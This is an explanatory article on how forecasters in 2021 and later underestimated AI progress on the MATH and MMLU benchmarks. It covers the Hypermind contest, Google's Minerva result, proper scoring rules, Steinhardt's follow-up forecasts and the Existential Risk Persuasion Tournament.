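# Why forecasters were surprised by AI progress on the MATH and MMLU tests

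## The two tests and how a forecast of a score is judged

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to score and compare AI systems. In August 2021, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters to predict the best scores that any system would reach on several benchmarks by June of each year up to 2025. Two of these benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, test language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text how to continue a passage. They answer a question by continuing the text after it. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. On the first deadline, 30 June 2022, the best scores on both tests were above the range that the forecasters had given a 90% probability, although many people who study AI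 describe its progress as smooth.

How bad a miss that was depends on what a point on each test is worth, and on how one marks a forecast.

### MATH

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, a harder exam for top AMC scorers. They set aside 7,500 problems for training models and 5,000 for the test. Each problem is labelled with a subject and a difficulty level from 1 to 5, where 1 marks the problems humans find easiest in that subject and 5 the hardest. More than half of the test problems are in algebra, intermediate algebra or prealgebra. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 1,187 test problems in algebra, 903 in intermediate algebra, 871 in prealgebra, 540 in number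 theory, 479 in geometry and 474 in counting and probability, which leaves 546 for precalculus.

The levels span a wide range of difficulty. Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets, hosts 500 of the test problems with their answers. In one level 1 problem, a small tin of peaches has 40 calories, which is 2% of a person's daily requirement, and the solver must find the whole requirement. One division gives 2,000. In a level 5 problem, the solver must count the ways seven people can sit round a table if no two of three named people may be neighbours, counting rotations as the same seating. One quick method is to seat the other four first, which can happen in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways. That leaves four gaps, and the three people must each take a different one, which they can do in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways, so the answer is 6 × 24 = 144. The arithmetic is trivial, but the solver has to think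 of seating the others first or else work through a set of cases.

Marking is automatic. The model writes its final answer in a designated box, and a program compares it with the reference answer. The program ignores a list of harmless differences (0.5 and 1/2 are the same number, units are optional, and the factors of a polynomial may come in any order) and counts everything else as wrong. There is no partial credit. The reasoning is not marked, so a model can earn the point with a bad argument, and Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of this.

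As a rough human comparison, six computer science students each had an hour to solve 20 random problems from the MATH test without a calculator. A student who dislikes mathematics got 8 right, or 40%. Three others got 13, 14 and 15. Two got 18, one of them a triple gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These scores deserve little weight as measurements, because four of the six students had co-written the paper and because a person whose true rate is 70% will often score ten points higher or lower on 20 questions. They do show that an untrained but numerate adult finds the test hard.

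Language models at the time did much worse. OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, in versions with 0.1 billion to 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. The best score came from a GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters that had extra training on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises. It solved about 15% of level 1 problems and about 4% of level 5 problems. The largest GPT-3, which was shown eight solved examples and had no extra training, scored 5.2%.

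### MMLU

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of what models had learned from reading across the range of subjects people study. Students gathered 15,908 questions from free online sources, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination and the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The test set contains 14,079 of these questions, with at least 100 in each subject. Subjects range from elementary mathematics and US history to professional law. One law question asks whether a salesman can recover damages after he ignores a warning sign and is injured by explosives that a householder buried in the driveway.

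Every MMLU question has four options. The evaluators show the model up to five sample questions with answers, then the real question, and count as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability of coming next. Guessing scores 25% on average, so a system that knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9%, about what a system would score if it knew a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. The three smaller versions scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about the same as guessing. The best result in the paper, 48.9%, came from UnifiedQA, a model with only 11 billion parameters and special training in answering questions.

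As with MATH, the human scores used for comparison on MMLU are rough. Paid workers from an online marketplace scored 34.5%. The 89.8% figure for experts is an estimate based on 95th-percentile test-takers' scores where available, such as about 87% for the medical licensing exam, and on educated guesses for the rest.

MATH scores run from near zero to 100%, while guessing on MMLU already earns some points and an expert scores only about 65 points higher, so a ten-point gain on one test may not mean as much as ten points on the other. The choice of questions hardly affects either score. With 5,000 problems, the sampling error of a MATH score near 50% is about 0.7 of a point, and it is smaller still on MMLU. A forecast that misses by tens of points has therefore misjudged the systems.

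### Saturation

Both tests are now saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the ceiling that the tests no longer separate systems. By 2025 the leading models were scoring around 90% or higher on each, which matches the MMLU paper's estimate for experts on that test. Testers had by then begun to drop the easier MATH problems. The research organisation Epoch AI runs its own version, *MATH Level 5*, using only the 1,324 level 5 problems, which it chose because current models had not yet saturated them. Harder tests have replaced the originals. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten options per question instead of four. *MathNet* (2026) contains 30,676 Olympiad-level problems from 47 countries, and when it was released in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.4% on its problem-solving task and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 69.3%.

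### What a forecast says, and when it is wrong

In 2021, the forecasters had to predict the state of the art, meaning the best score that anyone had credibly published for any system by a given date. A single number makes a poor forecast because nobody can tell afterwards whether a miss of five points was within the range the forecaster expected. A useful forecast is a probability distribution, which divides 100% probability among the possible scores.

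For example, a forecaster might think that next June's best score on some test is equally likely to fall above or below 40%, which makes 40% her median forecast. She gives a 5% chance to scores under 32% and a 5% chance to scores over 55%, so her 90% interval runs from 32% to 55%. The percentile of the outcome is the share of her probability that lay below the actual score. If the score is 40%, the percentile is 50 and she has no reason for surprise. If the score is 55%, the percentile is 95. If the score is 70%, the percentile might be 99.9, meaning she had given a score that high a one-in-a-thousand chance.

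A single extreme percentile proves little, because unlikely things happen. The usual test is calibration, meaning how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Across 100 calibrated forecasts, about ten outcomes should fall outside the 90% intervals, roughly five on each side, and the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. If the outcomes on the two tests were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see both land above their 90% intervals once in 400 tries. But the same language models take both tests, and an advance that raises one score tends to raise the other. If both outcomes always landed above their intervals together, the chance would be 1 in 20. Two misses in one year are therefore stronger evidence of poor calibration than one miss, but much weaker evidence than two unrelated misses.

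Calibration is also easy to achieve with vague forecasts. Someone who predicts a score between 5% and 95% every year will rarely be wrong but will give little information. Forecasting contests therefore use scoring rules, which turn a stated probability and an outcome into points or a payment. A rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

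Suppose the question is whether the best score on a test will pass 50% by next June, and a forecaster believes that the chance is 20%. Under the quadratic rule, or Brier score, her penalty is the square of the gap between the probability she states and the result, taking the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If she states q while really believing p, the penalty she should expect is

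p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Her choice of q affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p, so she does best to report her true belief, whatever it is. If the penalty were instead the unsquared gap between forecast and outcome, its expected value would be p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For any p below one half, this is smallest at q = 0, so she would do best to claim that the event is impossible.

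| Probability she states | Expected penalty, quadratic rule | Expected penalty, plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 20% (her real belief) | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Scoring a forecast by the plain gap between the probability and the outcome rewards forecasters for claiming more certainty than they have. To score a whole distribution, one can apply the quadratic rule at every possible threshold (will the score pass 10%, 11%, 12% and so on) and add up the penalties. Another proper rule takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The two rules differ most over big surprises, so how bad a far miss looks depends partly on which one is used. If a forecaster gave 1% to an event that then occurred, the quadratic penalty is 0.98, and if they gave 0.1%, it is 0.998, almost the same. The logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9.

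### Forecasters and their simplest rivals

Three kinds of forecasters appear repeatedly in the record on AI benchmarks. Hypermind, which ran the 2021 contest, is a company that recruits people to make forecasts and pays them by accuracy. Metaculus is a public website where anyone can enter a probability forecast. It combines the entries into a community forecast. Superforecasters are generalists with a strong measured record of forecasting. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's research team gave that name to the best performers in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011, and many people now use it loosely for anyone with a good record.

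Some questions are easy, so we have to compare the points these forecasters earned with those earned by a method that needs no judgement. The simplest such method is "no change", which takes the latest score as the forecast for the next date. It is an odd comparison for a state-of-the-art record, because the best published score cannot fall unless a result is retracted. "No change" therefore predicts the lowest possible outcome, and it is the best forecast only when progress stalls.

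The other method is to extend the trend by fitting a line to past results and continuing it. This takes more judgement than it seems to, because the forecaster must choose what to put on the horizontal axis and which scale to use for the score. (A straight line in percentage points will eventually pass 100%, which is one reason some forecasters convert scores to log-odds.) In the MATH paper, Hendrycks and colleagues put model size on the axis, assumed that accuracy rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in parameters, and concluded that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to score 40%. Two of their results are enough to reproduce this figure. Going from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters raised the GPT-2 score from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. The remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases, and 1.5 billion times 10²⁶ is roughly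 10³⁵. The largest GPT-3 had fewer than 10¹² parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues took this to mean that bigger models alone would not be enough and that the field needed new algorithms. Their forecast was therefore a conditional one about size, and it gave no date.

Forecasters in 2021 thus had a handful of MATH scores, all from about the same time, and had to predict the best score a year later. Many smooth curves pass through a single starting point, including one that reaches 10% after a year and one that reaches 50%. Progress can therefore look smooth once the later scores are in and still have surprised forecasters.

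## The 2021 forecasts and how far off they were

Jacob Steinhardt, the Berkeley professor whose group had released the MATH problems in March 2021, opened the contest on Hypermind that August. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, paid for it. Forecasters had until the end of September to enter probability distributions for the best score on each of four benchmarks on 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

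Besides MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt chose two tests of computer vision. In Something Something v2, a system names the action in each short video. The other test measures adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. An attacker alters each picture slightly to fool the system, and the score is the share of pictures that the system still sorts correctly. The contest also had two questions about computing power, which Steinhardt left out when he compared the forecasts with the results.

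Each question carried $5,000 in prizes, spread over the four deadlines. Hypermind raised the total for all six questions from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025, so if the questions shared the money equally, each had $500 in prizes for its 2022 forecast. Steinhardt put the number of participants at 60 to 70, which works out to about $8 per person for that forecast. Hypermind used a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but the prizes gave them little reason to spend much time on their answers.

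The rules on which results counted were generous. A laboratory could keep its system private, as long as it reported the score in a paper or through an official channel such as its own blog. On MATH, a model could write out its working before it answered and could train on anything except the test problems. On MMLU, the rules barred only models trained specifically on the benchmark's own questions. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt (2022) says he would settle unclear MATH cases himself, while unclear MMLU cases would depend on a public leaderboard.

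### The results in June 2022

| Benchmark | Median forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best score on that day | Difference in points | Inside the 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | No |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial (robustness) | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | Yes |

The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise 5.8 points from its starting value of 6.9%, but it rose 43.4 points, more than seven times as much. On MMLU, the best score in the original paper was 48.9%, so the median forecast implied a rise of about 8 points, and the actual rise was nearly 19. If we discount lucky guesses, the forecasters expected the share of known answers on MMLU to go from 32% to 43%, and it went to 57%.

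Progress on the video test was a little faster than the forecasters expected. They were too optimistic only about the robustness test. Steinhardt found this worrying because it suggested that AI systems were gaining abilities quickly while their resistance to attack improved slowly. The evidence for that contrast is weak, since it comes from one robustness test over one year, and the result was inside the forecasters' 90% interval.

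### Why 50.3% was a surprise

The robustness forecast was off by 3.8 points, which was within the range the forecasters had allowed for. The MATH result was surprising because it was above their 95th percentile, and Steinhardt described it as far out in the tail. The MMLU result was also in the far tail. If four calibrated forecasts were independent, two or more outcomes would fall outside their 90% intervals about one time in twenty. The chance is somewhat higher here because MATH and MMLU scores are linked.

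In 2021 the median forecasts for the MATH score were 21% for June 2023, 31% for June 2024 and 52% for June 2025. Each is about 1.5 to 1.7 times the forecast for the year before, so the forecasters expected progress to speed up in percentage points. But they expected the score to take nearly four years to reach a level that it reached in under one. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, near the middle of their range for 2025, which ran from about 40% to 60%.

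Steinhardt thought these forecasts were bold. He wrote in August 2021 that he had expected MATH to stay hard for AI systems in the near future, and that he had changed his views a good deal after seeing the median forecast of 52% for 2025. He doubted that the top of his own range for that year would have reached 50%. He said he would find a system that solved more than half of the problems impressive, and one that solved 80% very impressive. He extended the forecasters' curve and found that it would pass 80% by about 2028. "This still just seems wild to me," he wrote. He nevertheless assumed that the forecasters were right, and he raised his expectations for AI progress over the next four years.

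Steinhardt later argued that most machine learning researchers would have done worse than the forecasters. He reasoned that the forecasts were too low, his own expectations were lower still, and he considered himself more optimistic about progress than the typical researcher. He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what any model could do. None of those researchers had written down a forecast in advance, so nobody can check the claim. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt said that the expert opinions he had in mind came from informal hallway conversations, and he became more hopeful about experts who have a reason to think carefully and give numbers.

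### A record that moved on the last day

Google published the 50.3% result on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. If Google had published it a day later, the best published score at the deadline would have been 6.9%, and the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* dates the result to July 2022, but his *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, written within weeks of the result, gives 30 June.

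That holds only if nobody had published a better score in the meantime, and the paper behind the 50.3% indicates that nobody had. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen et al., 2022) introduced Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on technical text. The paper lists GPT-2's 6.9%, from the original MATH paper, as the previous published best. It also reports 8.8% for PaLM, the general model from which Google built Minerva, and 19.1% for davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had already made available to the public. The researchers measured both scores for this paper, so neither had raised the published record before Minerva.

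Lewkowycz and colleagues mention one earlier piece of work that came close. In 2021 Drori and colleagues tested an OpenAI model on 90 of the MATH problems, and also had Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, solve MATH problems by writing programs. Lewkowycz's team considers the 90-problem result hard to compare with their own because it covers so few problems and Drori's team changed how the questions were laid out. The use of programs also raises the question of whether a model may use a calculator, which the written rules did not address. In the discussion under *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, a commenter who had helped collect the human scores on MATH explained that the test assumes no calculator, and that a note saying so dated from early 2022, after the forecasts had closed. Another reader replied that nothing in the text of Steinhardt's question ruled calculators out. If someone had published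 a high score on the full test using programs that spring, Steinhardt would have had to decide whether it counted.

The record did not change for more than fifteen months, then rose by 43.4 points on 30 June 2022. Until that day, a forecast of "no change" made in September 2021 would have been exactly right, and the contest's median forecast was 5.8 points too high. After the rise, the median was 37.6 points too low.

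This happens because a published record depends on both how well systems can do and whether anyone has tested a good system and published the score. Someone who predicts the record for a fixed date has to predict both. Laboratories often know the next record long before the public does. One participant in the Hypermind contest said in the same discussion that he had stayed out of a later MMLU question because he had known the score of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, for many months before its release.

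Steinhardt's 2022 article lists the language models that set a new standard across many tests. The list allows a rough estimate of how likely it was, in September 2021, that nobody would publish a better MATH score by the deadline. Three such models came out between the start of 2019 and September 2021 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and UnifiedQA), a little over one a year. If such models arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in the nine months to June 2022 was a bit over 40%. Papers aimed specifically at mathematics would lower that figure, and general papers that skipped MATH would raise it. Three models on the list (Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM) came out in those nine months, but the published MATH record did not change until Minerva.

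A sensible forecast for MATH would therefore have had two peaks, with a large share of the probability on exactly 6.9%, in case nobody published a better result, and the rest spread widely over higher scores. The median of such a forecast is not very informative, because it may fall between the peaks, at a score the forecaster considers unlikely. If a forecast had put 40% of its probability on no change, 6.9% would have been an ordinary outcome, whereas a single narrow peak around 12.7% makes both 6.9% and 50.3% look surprising.

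Once a score of 50.3% had been published, the median forecasts of 21% for 2023 and 31% for 2024 were certain to be too low, because the record cannot fall. If the score had been published on 1 July 2022, it would not have counted against the forecast for 2022, but the other two would still have been wrong. By June 2023 the record was 69.6%, more than three times the forecast for that date.

On MMLU, a deadline in April 2022 would have given the same result as the actual one at the end of June. DeepMind, Google's sister company, reported 60.0% for its model Gopher on 8 December 2021, which was already above the median forecast for June 2022. Its next model, Chinchilla, scored 67.5% on 29 March 2022, and that was still the record at the deadline.

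### Were the forecasters at fault?

The contest may have been a poor way to find out what a careful person would have expected, a possibility Steinhardt took seriously. The prizes were small, Hypermind's forecasters may have known more about geopolitics than about machine learning, and its software limited the shapes a forecast could take. The contest also gave people a reason not to share their thinking. The forecaster Eli Lifland pointed out when he entered that the prize money was fixed, so one person's gain was another's loss, and that the question pages contained very little discussion.

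Steinhardt came to think his forecasters were either not very good at AI questions or not trying very hard. He may well be right, but two other forecasts suggest that better forecasters would also have been surprised.

Lifland's own forecast for MATH was further from the result than the crowd's. Steinhardt called him a superforecaster, and although Lifland declined the title because it is a trademark, he had a strong record. By 2022 he ranked ninth on Metaculus and first on Foretell, another forecasting site. He thought the Hypermind crowd was too optimistic about MATH, which he called an extremely challenging dataset, and he forecast slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the speed of progress. He also thought Steinhardt deferred too much to a crowd that anybody could join, but on MATH Steinhardt would have done better to defer even more. Lifland later described his own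 forecast as quite poor. Even so, he finished slightly above the middle of Hypermind's ranking for 2022, which suggests that many other entrants made similar mistakes.

The other forecast came from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI. Steinhardt paid them about $2,500, at a high hourly rate, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. They worked in Elicit, which let them draw a distribution of any shape, so small prizes and software limits cannot explain their answer. They saw only about a one in four chance that the best score in 2026 would be above 50.3%, a score that was reached in June 2022.

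The group's forecast for 2026 limits what it could consistently have predicted for 2022. The record cannot fall, so the chance of passing 50.3% by 2022 cannot be greater than the chance of passing it by 2026, which the group put at about 25%. Spreading that 25% evenly over five years would give the first year 5%, placing the June 2022 result at the 95th percentile. Most forecasters would give the first year less than an even share, so Steinhardt presumed that the result was well out in the tail. This is an inference, since the group made no forecast for 2022, but avoiding it would require an odd view of progress. The group's median for 2026 was below 50.3%, while the Hypermind crowd's median for 2025 was 52%, so the well-paid specialists expected slower progress than the crowd did.

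Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, so these two checks are not fully independent. People who work together tend to read the same arguments and make the same mistakes.

Hypermind's software also capped the width of the distributions, and the cap varied from question to question. Lifland complained about it when he published his forecasts, before anyone knew the results, and said that he would have made all of them wider. In the discussion under *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the contestant who had known GPT-4's score in advance also remembered the cap as a severe limit on some forecasts. He suspected that displaying the current score next to the question did further harm by pulling poorly informed people towards that score.

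The cap probably mattered more for MMLU than for MATH. On MATH, Lifland had not used the full width the site allowed. He would have put more weight on high scores if he could have combined several curves in one forecast, as Metaculus allows, but he was about 90% sure that the 50.3% result would still have been above his 95th percentile. On MMLU, he had written in his notes, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is standard deviation, a measure of width). He thought there was a 40% chance that a freer choice of shape would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval, and perhaps inside the crowd's as well. He made these estimates after the results were known and had an obvious reason to blame the cap, but he had complained about it beforehand.

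The MATH forecast would not have missed in 2022 if the result had come out one day later, but the cap on interval width does not explain that miss. The MMLU miss does not depend on the date, but wider intervals might have covered the result.

The cap was only one reason the distributions were too narrow, because forecasters seem to underestimate the chance of extreme outcomes even when their tools don't force them to. When Lifland reviewed his Metaculus record in 2022, he found that outcomes landed in the far tails of his distributions more often than they should have. Those forecasts covered many subjects besides AI, and he had made them with software that let him combine curves.

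Owain Evans, an AI researcher, argued after the results came out that forecasters in 2021 already had reason to make very wide forecasts. The MATH scores were low and only a few models had been tested on it, so nobody knew how much a serious attempt would raise them. He thought even a score of 80% by June 2022 deserved a probability above 5%. He suggested that forecasters look at how scores on other benchmarks had changed in the first year after publication, and gave the example of LAMBADA, on which a system has to guess the last word of a passage. The best score there rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same increase as on MATH.

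Evans acknowledged that he was speaking with hindsight and had made no forecast of his own. One example chosen after the event also proves little, because there are hundreds of benchmarks and some will always match. But forecasters in 2021 could have looked at more than one. A paper on the Dynabench project, published that year, plotted past scores on a number of benchmarks, and when Steinhardt's group looked at it in July 2022, they saw that many had large immediate gains followed by slower ones. Lifland similarly concluded that he had paid too little attention to how quickly language models tend to improve on new benchmarks, and had underestimated how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had drawn them into the field.

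## Forecasts made after the first miss, 2022 to 2025

After the first results, Steinhardt made his own forecasts, and on 17 July 2022 he published probability distributions for the best MATH and MMLU scores as of 30 June 2023. He and his research group had spent an hour listing considerations, looking up past scores, making first guesses and revising them after discussion. Metaculus was running the same two questions, and Hypermind took new forecasts until 14 August. All these forecasters had access to the 2022 results.

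### The results in June 2023

OpenAI's GPT-4 settled both questions. It scored 86.4% on MMLU with five sample questions in its prompt. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) reported a score of 69.6% on MATH for GPT-4 after some extra training on mathematics.

| For 30 June 2023 | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | 83% |
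| Hypermind median in mid-July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| "No change" | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Past trend, extended in a straight line | 85.1% | 81.9% |

The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, so neither should have surprised him. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* he ranked the Metaculus crowd slightly ahead of himself, because it was a little more optimistic than he was and his larger error was on MMLU, where he had been too pessimistic. (The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.)

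Hypermind did well on MATH, where its distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result. On MMLU, the result was far outside its distribution for the second year in a row, as Steinhardt had expected. Chinchilla, DeepMind's record holder, was weak on the 19 science and mathematics subjects, scoring 54.9% to the 75.0% of Google's Minerva. Those subjects make up a third of the test, so a model that matched Minerva on them and Chinchilla on the rest would have scored about 74.2%, 6.7 points above Chinchilla. Hypermind's median for the following summer was lower than that, and Google's Flan-PaLM had already scored 75.2% by October 2022. One participant wondered whether Hypermind's totals still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated, which would explain part of the error.

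In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt first projected MATH scores at their past pace of 2.9 points a month. (A more exact division gives 2.7 and a forecast of about 83%.) He expected progress to slow, as it had on the older benchmarks his group had looked at, and guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their earlier pace. That gave 71%, very close to the actual score. For MMLU he used 1.2 points a month, which takes the published record from 67.5% to 81.9%. The same pace gives about 89% if it starts from the 74.2% that the two existing models could reach in combination. The actual score fell between these two figures.

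These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, but the task had also become easier, because the MATH record for 2023 had to lie between 50.3% and 100%. Steinhardt gave a 10% chance to scores below 55% and a 10% chance to scores above 90%, so the middle 80% of his distribution covered 35 of the 50 possible points. A forecaster who knew only the current records and treated every possible score as equally likely would have had medians of 75% on MATH and 84% on MMLU. The results would have landed at the 39th and 58th percentiles of that forecast, so they would have been as unsurprising to this forecaster as they were to Steinhardt.

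Steinhardt's research improved his forecasts modestly under the logarithmic scoring rule. Near the actual scores, he had put about 20% more probability on each point than the even spread would have on MATH, and about 16% more on MMLU. The 2022 results would also have fallen well within the even spread, at its 47th percentile on MATH and its 36th on MMLU. But nobody proposed the even spread in advance, and it would do badly on any test where progress stalls.

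The four successful forecasts by Steinhardt and Metaculus are also weaker evidence than four independent successes would be. Steinhardt raised his MATH median from 71% to 73% after seeing that the Metaculus crowd was at 74%, and GPT-4 produced the results on both tests. In August 2023, a few weeks after the deadline, a paper reported that a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH. That score would have been at Steinhardt's 80th percentile if it had come before the deadline and if using code had been allowed, which was disputed.

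### Where the gains came from

Steinhardt had also listed the improvements he expected and what each might add, with five main items for MATH. Because a forecaster can reach the right number for the wrong reasons, he checked the list a year later.

| Expected source of improvement on MATH | Expected gain in points | What happened, with Steinhardt's estimate of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| A better way to choose among many attempted answers than Minerva's majority vote | 8, perhaps 25 | Lightman and colleagues gained about 10, but had trained on data the rules barred, so the gain did not count |
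| Extra training on more mathematical text | About 5 | GPT-4 had less of it than Minerva: about −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, perhaps 10 | Extra training on worked solutions: about 8 |
| A better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from | About 4, if anyone paid for it | GPT-4 had this: about 4 |
| A larger model | A couple | GPT-4 was probably larger: about 5 |

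He attributed another 2 points to GPT-4's larger amount of general training text. He had left this off the list by mistake because he estimated the effect of a bigger model as if the amount of training text would stay the same.

In Steinhardt's account, the biggest single gain came from a step meant to change the layout of GPT-4's solutions, not their accuracy. Lightman and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to write each step on its own line so that they could mark the steps. They had it write solutions to the training problems, kept those that ended in the right answer, and trained it on them. Steinhardt suspected that this also improved its reasoning, because a similar technique had raised another model's score from 74% to 82% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

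His estimates add up to 18 points, and the record rose by 19.3. The totals are close partly because Steinhardt could not measure any of these effects, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data, and the 4 points he credited to a better balance of size and text repeated his 2022 guess. He wrote that the better voting method was the only major improvement on his list that did not happen. By his own figures, the amount of extra mathematical training also fell, from the 26 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) Google used for Minerva to the 1.5 billion used by Lightman and colleagues. Two of the five items therefore added nothing to the official score, and his median came out close because the others added more than he expected.

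On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from general improvements in language models, with little work aimed at the test itself. He had given a 65% chance that someone would combine Chinchilla's strengths with Minerva's, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether GPT-4 did so. He had given a 20% chance to a system that looked up facts in stored documents, but no such system set the record. GPT-4 reached 86.4% without step-by-step prompting, another improvement he had listed. Nearly all the gain came from scaling up, which he thought he had slightly underrated.

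### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger group made forecasts in the same months for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament was mainly about the chance of catastrophe or human extinction, but participants also answered many short-run questions, some about AI benchmarks.

The tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. They first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups of either superforecasters or specialists. Later, each superforecaster group merged with a specialist group, and the members debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.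 The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither side's views on the large risks much.

The tournament had 169 participants, but published accounts differ on how many were superforecasters and how many were experts. The institute's overview, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. It has probably swapped the two numbers, because 89 superforecasters completed a survey before the tournament began.

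Most first-stage forecasts came in around July 2022, just as Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on MATH. The superforecasters saw only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, about five points above Minerva's. GPT-4 passed 55% within a year. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher than the superforecasters'. Steinhardt thought the superforecasters had failed to anticipate Minerva, but allowed that some may have run out of time to revise their forecasts.

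Both groups made their final forecasts around October, after the news had spread. One participant cited Steinhardt's article on the first results and took it "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was now 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%.

To evaluate these forecasts without waiting until 2024, Steinhardt compared them in August 2023 with what the Metaculus crowd then expected. A 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being exceeded, but the crowd gave a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentiles were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. Steinhardt's own 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was a score of 97.5%, and the crowd gave a 7% chance of a higher score. He attributed the difference to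 practice, since most novices make their 95% intervals too narrow.

The results were known by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a multiple-choice test of reading long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, a milestone the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky also had a bet about.

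| What happened | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold level by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If the probability given for each test score means the chance of a score at least that high, the MATH result was at about the 79th percentile of the experts' forecast and the 91st of the superforecasters'. The MMLU result was at about the 75th and 93rd. All four are inside a 90% interval, whereas both tests' results were outside the 2021 forecasters' 90% intervals. The superforecasters also missed by less than Steinhardt had feared after his check against Metaculus. But both groups' forecasts were too low on every question, and two of the results were nearly outside the superforecasters' range.

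Olympiad gold is a yes-or-no outcome, so the scoring rules apply directly. Under the quadratic rule, the experts' penalty is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, so they look almost equally bad. Under the logarithmic rule, the penalties are 2.5 and 3.8. The result favours the experts' forecast by almost four to one, but one event cannot prove that the superforecasters' 2.3% was wrong, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen.

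### Simple rules against people

The institute also compared the participants with the two methods that need no judgement, "no change" and extending the trend. Over all 38 resolved questions, the typical individual did not beat either. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts. There is weak evidence that the median beat "no change", but it was no more accurate than extending the trend.

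Much of the human forecasters' apparent failure comes from the kinds of question on the list. Many were about rare events that did not occur. A forecast of "no change" gives such an event no probability and scores perfectly, while a careful person who says 3% scores slightly worse, even though 3% may well have been the better judgement. Other questions were about quantities that change slowly, for which it is hard to do better than assuming last year's value or last year's pace.

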